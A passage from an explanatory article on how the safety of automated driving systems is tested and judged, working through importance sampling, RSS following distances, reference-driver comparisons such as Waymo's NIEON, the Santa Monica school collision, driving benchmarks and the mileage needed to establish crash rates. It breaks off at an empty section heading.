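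The set-up may explain why the comparison did badly. Because the paths and speeds are fixed, delaying both cars by two seconds changes two of the three inputs but produces exactly the same crash. A method based only on the inputs can therefore count one crash several times.

The ego vehicle in this study never brakes or steers, so the results are timings at which a car that ignores traffic would get hit. They aren't evidence about any particular ADS. A real ADS would avoid some of these crashes, and by slowing down it might create others that the search didn't cover. The other car can also go through the roundabout at up to 30 m/s (67 mph), and faster impacts score higher, with no penalty for implausible driving.

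A search also can't produce scenarios outside the space its designers defined. For example, a search that varies only two entry times and a speed will never add a cyclist. *SPHINX* (2026) makes this criticism of search methods in general and describes newer generators that rely on language models. In one of these, LLM-Attacker, several language-model agents choose which road users should attack the ego vehicle and revise the scenario after each simulation. This allows more variety, but Zhao and colleagues argue that adversarial methods tend to amplify risk more than they reproduce how real crashes unfold.

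### A share of crashes is not a crash rate

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, a car cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway while errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. The paper compares random errors with errors found by two search methods. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, with rewards for errors that are likely and lead to a collision. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly retrains a generator on the most dangerous errors it has produced so far.

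| Method | Runs | Share ending in collision | Average log-probability of the errors in collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | None to measure |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The truck's software was the same in every row. The 94.6% reflects how good the search was at causing collisions, and the errors it used were far less likely than those the diffusion method found. While tuning adaptive stress testing, Warner and colleagues got collision shares from 3% to 100% by changing only the search settings.

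With no collisions in 2,000 random runs, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670 at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to this one manoeuvre with this assumed pattern of errors.

Counting crashes can also exaggerate the number of separate problems. Warner and colleagues grouped 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing by their pattern of errors and found three clusters, so fixing one weakness might eliminate a hundred crashes.

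Some of the crashes may not be the software's fault. Warner and colleagues class four of nine collisions found by the diffusion method as unavoidable because the required deceleration exceeded 7 m/s², more than the truck could manage. But it passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, on average. Required deceleration rises sharply at the end of almost any crash, so the truck might have avoided some of these four by braking sooner.

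### Weighting the crashes

Importance sampling is a way to get a crash rate from tests that contain far more danger than real traffic. The tester records how much more often each scenario occurs in the test than on the road, then scales its crashes down to match. For *n* test runs, the estimate is

crash rate ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *I*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *x* is the scenario in one run, and *I*(*x*) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. *p*(*x*) is the scenario's natural frequency and *q*(*x*) is its frequency in the test. The run's weight is *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

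Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one trip in 100,000, so *p* is 0.00001. The tester includes this event in one simulated trip in ten, so *q* is 0.1 and each of these trips has a weight of *p*/*q*, or 0.0001. If 20 of 1,000 simulated trips end in a crash, all of them with this pedestrian, the estimate is 20 × 0.0001 / 1,000 = 0.000002, or two crashes per million trips. The unweighted crash rate, 2%, is 10,000 times too high.

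The answer is easy to check. About 100 of the 1,000 trips include the pedestrian, and the car hits the pedestrian in about a fifth of those. In natural traffic, the pedestrian appears in one trip in 100,000, so the crash rate is about a fifth of that, or two in a million. A tester using natural traffic would need 500,000 trips on average to see one crash.

In the same example, one crash on a trip without the pedestrian would raise the estimate to about 0.0011, more than 500 times its earlier value. Such trips make up nearly all natural trips and nine-tenths of the test, so each has a weight of about 1.1. Finding dangerous pedestrian scenarios efficiently therefore doesn't help if the car sometimes crashes on ordinary trips.

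The method also needs *q* to be above zero wherever a crash could happen, because a situation that never comes up in testing adds nothing to the estimate. Very small values of *q* are also a problem because they can give a single crash an enormous weight. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits the weights by mixing some natural scenarios into the test. If a tenth of the runs come from natural traffic, no weight can be larger than 10.

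Knowing *p* is a harder problem. If pedestrians actually step out on one trip in 10,000, the estimate above is ten times too low, and running more simulations won't fix it. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) points out that the reference distribution required by classical importance sampling is rarely known in realistic testing.

### Simulated traffic with more dangerous drivers

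A single cut-in has only a few variables to weight, but a drive across town involves many vehicles, each of which could do something dangerous at any moment, and most of those moments don't matter. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues presented a method for handling this problem, called dense reinforcement learning, in *Nature* in 2023. They removed the long uneventful stretches from the training data and kept the moments that demanded action, such as another driver running a red light, according to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023). The simulated drivers trained on those moments then forced the car to deal with rare dangers much more often.

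Researchers tested real cars in virtual traffic on two tracks in Michigan. Their university says the method can cut test mileage by 99.99%. According to NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, the study focused on road layout and moving objects, and could be extended to conditions such as weather.

Liu's group has since turned this approach into a proposed independent test and set out the steps in Part I. At each moment, the simulator takes every move a nearby vehicle might make and multiplies the move's probability in real traffic by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash. It then adds up the results for each vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the adversary and makes its dangerous moves more often than normal, while the others drive naturally. The weight of the trip is the product of the *p*/*q* ratios at each step. If the adversary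 makes two moves that are each 100 times more likely than in real traffic, the trip has a weight of 1/10,000.

The simulator estimates the chance of a crash using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. This shouldn't bias the final rate, but it makes the test less efficient for an automated driving system that fails in situations people handle well.

In Part II, Liu and colleagues applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. After about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, the university's test town, they estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles. The human rate they use is 3.00 per million miles, so Autoware's estimated rate was about 1,000 times higher.

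The test also found an unexpected bug. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position relative to the ego vehicle, the software replanned its path and then got stuck. Liu and colleagues reported the bug, and the Autoware developers fixed it. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the group's simulator, argues that interactive traffic can expose system-specific weaknesses that a fixed list of scenarios may miss.

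### Coverage

A set of tests can leave out whole types of situation, or it can include the right types but miss the values at which a car fails. The second part of the independent test checks basic skills with 14 scenario types. The corresponding types of crash make up 63.3% of reported crashes in the county around Mcity. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, gave 71.5% for the same 14. Both figures depend on broad categories such as rear-end collisions, and a test of one rear-end scenario might leave out most of the causes of these collisions.

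To cover the values within a type, Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. They count an easy case as covering a wide range of similar cases and a hard case as covering a narrow range, then add cases until they reach 95% confidence. The assumption is reasonable for braking, where slightly more distance usually helps. But the roundabout bug appeared only when the two cars were in a specific position, so a car could pass the cases on either side of that position and still get stuck.

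Autoware passed six of the 14 types in both versions of the study, but only four were the same.

| Scenario type | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | Failed, 46 cases | Passed, 36 cases |
| Another car drifts over from the same direction | Failed, 46 cases | Passed, 36 cases |
| Ego vehicle turns left across traffic | Passed, 53 cases | Failed, 91 cases |
| Ego vehicle merges into a roundabout | Passed, 40 cases | Failed, 40 cases |

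In the 2026 left-turn test, only 2.56% of runs ended in a collision, so a smaller set of cases could easily have missed the problem. The number of cases can't explain the roundabout result, but different cases, a software change or chance could. Whatever the cause, a pass on 40 or 50 cases is weaker evidence than the word "competency" suggests.

### From the simulator to the road

Even a perfectly weighted estimate gives only the crash rate in the simulator. Whether that rate applies to real roads depends on how well the simulator reproduces other people's driving, the sensor data and the car's own movement.

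Liu and colleagues report that human drivers in their simulator crash 2.93 times per million miles, very close to the real rate of 3.00. However, Part I describes how they repeatedly adjusted the probabilities of driver error to bring simulated crashes into line with real ones, so the match mainly shows that the adjustment worked. A stronger check would be to adjust the simulator to one city and then use it to predict the crash rate in another.

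The simulated drivers could also be crashing for different reasons than real drivers do. In the implementation, they make mistakes by temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. But in the research that Part I relies on, recognition failures account for only about 41% of crashes, and bad decisions for another 33%. A driver who hasn't seen the ego vehicle behaves differently from one who has seen it and misjudged the gap, so an ADS that copes with the first might not cope with the second.

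The gap in perception is bigger, because Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception module and gave the rest of the software the true position of every object. In a test like this, Uber's software would have been given Elaine Herzberg's correct classification and position, which would have removed the errors that started the sequence in Tempe. Autoware's 3.01 crashes per thousand miles is therefore an estimate for planning with perfect perception, and the complete system would probably do worse.

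Track tests can close part of the gap. Liu and colleagues drove a real Lincoln running Autoware among virtual vehicles and saw crashes similar to those in simulation, but these tests also bypassed perception. They then tested a Tesla that had to detect a robotic dummy car and a dummy child with its own cameras. It passed all ten cases at about 20 mph. Even if those cases were a random sample of such encounters, the Tesla's failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

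Learned simulators that generate sensor data could eventually let testers include perception in large-scale tests. Zhou and colleagues describe Genesis, a 2025 model that generates camera video with matching lidar data, but they consider the evidence for such models early and in need of broader validation. Video that looks right to a person may still lack the details that make a particular network mistake a pedestrian for a bicycle. To find out, testers would have to run the same scenarios in the simulator and on a track, and check whether the ADS fails in the same ones.

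## How to judge whether the car took the right action

Even with a perfect simulator, someone has to decide whether the car's response was right. Checking only whether it hit anything can be too lenient or too harsh. This test passes the car that drove past the hidden pedestrian at 15 m/s and avoided a crash only because the pedestrian heard it. It also fails a car that is waiting at a red light when another driver runs into it.

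Another common test is to compare the car's plan with what a human driver did in the same place. Average displacement error (ADE) is the average distance between the planned position *p* and the recorded driver's position *r* at the same moments:

ADE = (1/*T*) × Σ |*p*(*t*) − *r*(*t*)|

where *T* is the number of moments compared.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 15 metres behind a cyclist riding at 5 m/s. The recorded driver stayed at 10 m/s and drew level with the cyclist after 3 seconds, with 0.8 metres between them. One plan brakes at 2 m/s² until it matches the cyclist's speed, then follows about 9 metres behind. Another plan keeps to the recorded driver's speed but drifts sideways towards the cyclist at 0.3 m/s.

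| Time | Error of the plan that waits | Error of the plan that drifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.0 m | 0.3 m |
| 2 s | 4.0 m | 0.6 m |
| 3 s | 8.75 m | 0.9 m |
| 4 s | 13.75 m | 1.2 m |
| Average | 6.9 m | 0.75 m |

The drifting plan hits the cyclist but scores nine times better. Displacement error also rewards a car for copying bad driving. If the recorded driver sped past a row of parked vans, a plan that slows down for them will score worse than one that also speeds.

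Assessors have better options, which fall roughly into formal rules, models of a competent human driver, and composite scores.

### A formal rule for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS starts from the premise that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it. But a car can avoid causing crashes and allow for other people's reasonable mistakes.

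RSS formalises five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another. The first rule is the easiest to work through.

In the worst case the ego vehicle should be ready for, the car ahead is travelling at speed *u* and suddenly brakes at *B*, the hardest braking the rule assumes. It stops after *u*²/(2*B*) metres.

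The ego vehicle, travelling at *v*, needs a response time *ρ* before it brakes. It may even be speeding up at a rate *a* during that time, so it covers *vρ* + ½*aρ*² metres and reaches a speed of *v* + *aρ*. It then brakes at *b*, the least braking it promises to apply, and needs another (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) metres to stop. The gap has to make up the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

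*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Comparing where the cars stop is enough because *b* is smaller than *B*. Once the two cars are at the same speed, the front car slows down faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose the ego vehicle and the car ahead are both travelling at 15 m/s. If the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, it covers 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 metres and reaches 16 m/s before it starts to brake. Braking at 4 m/s², it then needs 16²/(2 × 4) = 32 metres to stop. The car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and needs 15²/(2 × 8) = 14.1 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 7.75 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres.

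That is a headway of 1.7 seconds, which is not extreme. The table of minimum following distances in the 2021 text of UN Regulation No. 157 (copy published by Lexploria) gives about 23 metres at this speed.

To judge a real event, an assessor finds the moment when the gap became too small and checks what each car did next. The ego vehicle may take its full response time to react, but must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If another driver cuts in and leaves too little room, the ego vehicle breaks the rule only if it then fails to brake as required.

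Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the RSS rules for cars travelling in the same direction or towards each other.

RSS identifies some dangers that time to collision misses. In the earlier example, a car doing 31 m/s cut in 6 metres ahead of an ego vehicle doing 30 m/s, and time to collision was infinite. With the braking values above, RSS requires about 75 metres. The rule can also be demanding. At 30 m/s, 75 metres is a headway of 2.5 seconds, and on a busy motorway another driver will move into a gap that big.

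### The answer depends on what the car assumes

The proof is only as reliable as the values used in it. In the 15 m/s example, changing one assumed value at a time gives very different distances.

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Original values | 25.7 m |
| Car ahead may brake at 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |
| Car ahead may stop instantly | 39.8 m |
| Ego vehicle takes 1 s to respond | 38.1 m |
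| Ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² | 15.0 m |

A developer could cut the required gap by two-fifths by claiming that its car will brake harder. That claim may hold on dry tarmac, but it won't on ice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that assuming very hard braking by the vehicle in front covers more real events, but that a car can't drive in normal traffic if it assumes every vehicle ahead could stop instantly. They want regulators to set the values for these assumptions.

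Regulators have mostly not specified what a car may assume about other road users. An IEEE (2022) presentation on the standard IEEE 2846 noted that German rules let a car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and that regulation at the time included little else of the kind.

IEEE 2846 lists which behaviours of other road users a developer must make assumptions about. When a car is following another, the developer must assume a limit on how hard the one ahead will brake. When a pedestrian is crossing the road, the developer must assume limits on the pedestrian's speed, how quickly they turn and how long they take to respond. The standard defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

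But the standard leaves the values to the developer, and they matter a lot. A literature review that accompanied it found an average speed of 1.5 m/s for pedestrians at one kind of crosswalk, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers in one study, and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for running jaywalkers in another group of sources. At these speeds, someone 4.5 metres from the car's path would reach it in 3, 1 or 0.4 seconds respectively. The highest speed is roughly the top speed of the fastest sprinter in history, and a car that allowed for it on every pavement would barely move.

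An amendment adds scenarios with lane changes and more types of road user, and a companion document, IEEE 3321, describes how to choose and validate the values. IEEE (2026) lists eight companies with votes in the working group, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. Developers should be involved because they have the data, but an assessor shouldn't take a developer's chosen limits as settled and should ask how often real road users exceed them.

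IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception and prediction. Like the criticality metrics, RSS is affected by those errors if it relies on the car's own estimate of the scene, so an assessor needs to apply it to what was actually on the road.

### Comparing the car with a model driver

An assessor can compare the car with a reference driver instead of writing rules for it. A reference driver is a model of a competent human driver that engineers can put in the same scenario. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024), UN Regulation No. 157 uses reference drivers to decide which collisions are preventable in three types of scenario.

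The regulation has two such models. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) traces the "competent and careful" driver to Japan's delegation at the UN, and the "fuzzy safety model", which builds on RSS, to the European Commission's research centre. "Fuzzy" means that the model rates danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of switching from safe to unsafe at a single distance.

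*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the fuzzy model's parameters. The driver responds after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s², with deceleration increasing at no more than 12.65 m/s³. Comfortable braking is 4 m/s².

In the cut-in from the earlier section, the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s when a car travelling at 22 m/s enters its lane 24 metres ahead. A simplified driver who always brakes as hard as the fuzzy model allows would lose 6 metres of the gap before responding and about 7 more while slowing to 22 m/s. That leaves about 11 metres, so an ADS that crashes in this scenario has failed.

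With an initial gap of 12 metres, the reference driver would crash too, so the assessor would excuse the ADS. If the reference driver took 1.5 seconds to respond, the gap below which the assessor excuses a crash would rise from about 13 metres to 19. A slower reference driver therefore makes the test easier to pass.

This concern applies to the regulation's models. When researchers tested both in simulations of 38 real near-crashes, one model generally braked later than the human drivers had. The fuzzy model also doesn't brake for a car alongside unless that car is already moving towards its lane. Many drivers ease off earlier, when they see someone coming up fast behind a lorry in the next lane.

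Waymo's reference driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares NIEON with Waymo's automated driving system. The paper argues that a fixed response time is unrealistic, because people respond faster when danger is obvious and slower when it develops gradually.

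In NIEON, the driver starts with an expectation, such as that an oncoming car will wait before turning left. Analysts mark when evidence against this expectation first appears and when it becomes clear. A statistical model based on real driving estimates the response time from the interval between these two points. After this response time, the driver brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², with deceleration increasing at 30 m/s³, and may also swerve left or right. This response is much more forceful than the one in the fuzzy model.

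### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Scanlon and colleagues began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports and other records. The researchers then excluded road users that the Waymo car couldn't stand in for, such as heavy trucks, and roads where it didn't operate, including those with speed limits above 45 mph. That left 72 crashes.

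The Waymo car replaced one road user at a time in simulation. In 52 runs, it replaced the person whose surprising action, such as running a red light, had led to the crash. It avoided the crash in all 52 by not taking that action.

In the other 39 runs, the Waymo car had to respond to somebody else. Three of these were rear-end crashes that the car in front could not have prevented. In another 20, the Waymo car avoided a crash without an urgent manoeuvre. In the remaining 16, it had to brake or steer sharply, and only these runs tested it against NIEON.

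| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo car | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the collision | 12 | 10 |
| Collided, with lower injury risk than in the original crash | 4 | 5 |
| Collided, with no reduction in injury risk | 0 | 1 |
| Overall reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

All six of NIEON's collisions involved someone turning left across its path. In three of them, NIEON hadn't started to brake or steer before impact. The Waymo car did better mostly because it responded sooner.

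A difference of two crashes is small and could easily be due to chance. The Waymo car's lower injury risk in all six cases is more persuasive. The simulation also included sensor noise and processing delays, which the Autoware tests described earlier left out. However, every author worked for Waymo, and the study used Waymo's own simulator. Waymo first released the study in 2022, so the results describe its software from that time.

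The most important limitation of the design is that NIEON takes over from the Waymo car when the conflict starts, so it starts with the Waymo car's speed and position. In one case, this made NIEON's result worse than the original crash. The human driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, but the Waymo car was at the limit, so NIEON hit the turning vehicle slightly faster than the human had.

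Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that judging how well a car stays out of conflicts would need an additional reference model. Their method measures how well the car escapes a conflict, but not whether it should have been in one. This gap is serious because the Waymo car avoided more of the responder crashes by staying out of conflicts than by emergency manoeuvres.

### The child in Santa Monica

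At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and a large SUV in front of it. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

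Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It adds that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's "peer-reviewed model". Waymo doesn't name the model or show the calculation, but the description fits NIEON.

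If both figures are right, the difference is important, because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. At 6 mph it has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph. If the Waymo car and the human both braked the way NIEON does, the whole difference would come from starting to brake about a quarter of a second sooner, which is a plausible advantage for a computer.

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that a careful driver would have adjusted to the setting before the child was visible. Other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby, and drivers should expect a child to appear from between cars at drop-off time. Critics didn't dispute that computers react quickly, but Koopman told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have much worse safety records than old ones despite their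 quicker reflexes. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, called on Waymo to release the video.

The car was doing 17 mph where the limit was 25, which counts in Waymo's favour. But it was only about 40 feet past the end of a stretch where the limit was 15.

By a rough calculation, the car would have stopped just short of the girl if it had been doing 15 mph instead of 17 when it began to brake, at the same distance from her. With constant braking, stopping distance is proportional to the square of the speed, so the distance in which a car slows from 17 to 6 mph is enough to stop it from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. This assumes that Waymo's speeds are accurate and that braking was steady, but it doesn't depend on how hard the car braked.

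Comparing the car with NIEON can't produce this answer, because NIEON would also start at 17 mph. So Waymo's claim that its car did better than an attentive human may be true of the last second or so, but it leaves out the decision that could have prevented the collision.

Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* correctly describes Koopman's standard as stronger than the always-attentive driver, but it is also harder to apply because nobody has said how much a "careful and competent" driver slows down for a crossing guard, in miles per hour. Without that number, assessors could easily conclude after any crash that the car should have been going slower. They could make the standard testable by recording how fast people with good safety records drive past schools at drop-off time, then using that speed in the reference model.

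NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough given the school and the children nearby. The NTSB's account, released on March 3, doesn't give a cause.

### Adding it up into a score

A reference driver gives a verdict on one scenario at a time. Researchers who compare driving models want one number for thousands of scenarios, which benchmarks provide. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark introduced in 2024, takes real recorded scenes, asks a model for a four-second plan and simulates the car following it. The original score for a scene is

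score = *NC* × *DAC* × (5 × *EP* + 5 × *TTC* + 2 × *C*) / 12

*NC* is 1 if the car causes no collision, ½ if it hits a static object and 0 if it is at fault in a collision with another road user. *DAC* is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it doesn't. The terms in brackets measure progress along the route (*EP*), comfort (*C*) and whether the car keeps an adequate time to collision (*TTC*), each from 0 to 1.

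Because of the multiplication, the plan that drifts into the cyclist scores 0, however smoothly it does so. The plan that waits covers about 26 metres in four seconds, out of a possible 40, so its progress is 0.66. If it gets full marks for everything else, it scores (3.3 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.86, and now correctly ranks above the plan that hits the cyclist.

The weights are still a matter of judgment. In this formula, making progress counts as much as keeping a safe time to collision, and a plan that passes the cyclist without incident scores higher than one that waits. This ranking may be reasonable on a wide road but not on a narrow one.

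NAVSIM also doesn't let the other traffic react to the car's plan. Bench2Drive does, because it is a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what happens next. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely adopted closed-loop benchmark. It runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA's public leaderboard multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions, and one collision with a pedestrian halves the score. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route can therefore get 50 out of 100, the same as a car that drives perfectly but stops halfway.

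An average score can hide crashes. Suppose one model scores 0.9 in every scene because it is a little slow, and another scores 1 in nine out of ten scenes but crashes in the tenth and scores 0. Both average 0.9, but only the first should be allowed on the road. Anyone using a benchmark to assess safety should look at the scenes with a score of 0 before the average.

A high score also doesn't show that the car understood the scene. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two driving models, ORION and Alpamayo, do well on trajectory measures even though ORION's stated reasoning contradicts itself and Alpamayo's switches between turning left and right. *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts at a European Commission workshop thought explanations might help to establish whether a car passed a hard test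 because it recognised the situation or because some artificial condition of the test had changed.

### When the yardsticks disagree

A car is travelling at 12 m/s on a road with a solid centre line when a cyclist falls into its lane 12 metres ahead. The car takes half a second to respond, which leaves it 6 metres to stop. That would require braking at 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can manage, so the car will hit the cyclist if it stays in its lane. The opposite lane is empty, but swerving into it means crossing the solid line, which breaks a traffic rule.

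Hardly anyone would want the car to stay in its lane. The fifth RSS rule requires it to swerve, because it can avoid one crash without causing another. A reference driver that can steer might do the same. But a checker that fails every crossing of a solid line would mark the swerve as wrong, and a benchmark with a heavy penalty for entering the oncoming lane might score it almost as badly as the collision. Kriston and colleagues report that the workshop experts thought breaking a traffic rule is sometimes necessary for safety, but that current regulation is too inflexible to allow it.

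The answer changes if the cyclist is riding steadily at 5 m/s and the car crosses the line to get past. Waiting is safe, so the car would be breaking the rule only to save time. Britain's Highway Code allows drivers to cross a solid line to overtake a cyclist if the road is clear and the cyclist is doing 10 mph or less, but this cyclist is doing about 11 mph.

The car also has to account for oncoming traffic. For two cars driving towards each other, the RSS safe distance gives both room to respond and stop. If both are travelling at 15 m/s and brake at 4 m/s², with the other values as before, each needs 39.75 metres. The car should therefore have about 80 metres of clear road between it and any oncoming vehicle, and it shouldn't pull out if a bend hides the road beyond 50 metres.

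RSS and comparison with a reference driver can also give different verdicts on braking. When the ego vehicle brakes hard for the shadow of a bridge, the RSS following rule puts the responsibility on the driver behind, who should have left enough room, but an attentive human wouldn't have braked at all. An assessor who relies only on the rule will therefore pass a car that keeps causing rear-end crashes.

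One sensible way to handle these conflicts is to rank the requirements before testing starts. Avoiding injury should come first, then obeying road markings, then progress and comfort. A car that breaks a lower requirement should pass only if obeying it would have broken a higher one, which the tester can check by simulation. For the fallen cyclist, the tester would rerun the scenario with the car braking in its own lane, and again with the car approaching more slowly, in case an earlier decision could have made the swerve unnecessary.

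## What road mileage and incidents show

Driving on public roads exposes a car to scenarios that nobody thought to include when assessing it against rules, reference drivers or benchmarks. An assessor can count a fleet's crashes on those roads, divide by the miles driven and compare the resulting rate with that of human drivers. But the worst outcomes are rare, so measuring how often they happen takes an enormous amount of driving.

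### How many miles prove a low rate

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death and its true rate is *r* deaths per mile. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. An assessor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest rate left satisfies

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

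The same formula gives the bound of 1 in 670 for the truck that had no collisions in 2,000 simulated runs.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

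The requirement rises to about 435 million miles if the fleet has one death and about 578 million if it has two. Even a fleet with no deaths would need 2.75 billion miles to show a death rate one-tenth of the human rate. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles to collect.

Kalra and Paddock's RAND study concluded that developers couldn't prove safety by test driving before release. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the study's minimum, but it drove most of them after it began selling rides. Waymo publishes no separate death rate and, even at that total, considers its mileage too low to compare one with that of human drivers. The RAND benchmark also includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out.

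### What a software update does to the evidence

The calculation assumes that every mile was driven by the same system, but a developer can change how its whole fleet drives overnight with a software release. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's defect report to the regulator, a release dated August 20, 2025 made its cars start moving again while stopped for school buses, which earlier releases had not done. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July, before that release, so those miles could not have revealed the problem.

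Starting again from zero with each release would leave an assessor with far too little evidence. Waymo deployed that release widely in mid-September and had replaced it by November 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened its investigation, puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so the release drove roughly 16 million miles. Even without a death, the upper bound on the death rate would be 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human rate.

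Starting from zero is also too strict, because most of the software carries over and the developer tests each change. A post on the System Safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, recommends asking how much the driving adds to existing confidence. Suppose a new release causes either one serious crash per 100 million miles or one per 5 million, and it then drives 10 million miles without a serious crash. An assessor who was 90% confident in the better rate can now be about 98% confident, while one who started at 50% reaches only 87%.

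Fleet mileage can't replace good testing before an update. Waymo pools all its releases when it calculates crash rates because, it says, smaller groups would have too few crashes to compare. It uses a separate internal process to decide whether each new release is ready.

### Waymo's crash rates

Injuries are now common enough to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Waymo takes its crash data from reports that companies must file under a federal order and compares it with police records for human drivers. The comparison covers Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, and uses crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

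| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92% to 98% |

The intervals in the table come from a simpler calculation than the ones Waymo plots on its charts. They use Waymo's published figures and treat the human benchmark as exact, so they account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. The interval for serious injuries is the widest of the four because the figures imply only about three such crashes, where average human drivers would have had 58.

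Three of the five areas show a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but the 3/*n* rule gives very different upper bounds on the true rates. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no such crashes in 67.1 million miles, so the true rate is probably below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, it had none in 8.6 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta result is therefore compatible with Waymo's cars having more serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

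The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected from human drivers, and 9 that injured cyclists, against 65. Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. We can't tell from the totals how many of these followed a needless stop, like the one for a bridge's shadow.

### Is the comparison fair?

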